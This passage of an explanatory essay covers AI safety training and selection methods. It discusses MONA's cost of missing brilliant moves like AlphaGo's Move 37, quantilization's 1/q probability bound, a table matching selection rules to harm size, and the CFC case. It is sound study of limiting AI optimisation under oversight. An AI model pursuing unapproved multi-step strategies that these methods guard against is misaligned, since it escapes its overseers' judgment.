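The MONA paper gives Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of what its method would lose. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would have rated it poorly, so an AI trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. Farquhar and colleagues intended the method for systems much more capable than people. They didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring and fixing problems was still enough.

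Quantilization has the same drawback, and its size is easy to calculate. It guarantees that no group of plans becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the source, and this limit applies to brilliant plans as well as dangerous ones. If a source produces a certain discovery once in a million plans, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will pick it at most once in 10,000. Someone could run it thousands of times to find the discovery, but the risk from carrying out all those plans would add up until the guarantee no longer gave useful protection. Testing the plans before carrying them out would avoid this, provided that a safe test exists.

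The best setting depends on how bad the harm could be. Suppose that in the example of 10,000 plans, each point of score is worth one unit of benefit. Using the average scores and risks from the earlier table, the best of the five rules would be:

| Cost of the harm | Best rule |
|---|---|
| 1 unit | Always take the top plan |
| 10 units | Top 100 at random |
| 100 units | Top 1,000 at random |
| 1,000 units | Carry out none of them |

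A reviewer who knew the size of the harm could choose the right row. But when the variable is missing, she usually doesn't know the size either. She can only judge how far the effects might spread and whether anyone could undo them. This favours loose rules for experiments like Ginkgo's, where the protein mixtures stayed in small wells and an unusual result did little harm, and strict rules for anything that spreads, lasts or multiplies.

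In 1930, a small trial of refrigerators using chlorofluorocarbons would have revealed no problem. Only a rule against releasing large amounts of a long-lasting gas without knowing what would happen to it could have protected the ozone layer. But that rule would also have kept people using refrigerators that could poison them until someone found another replacement.
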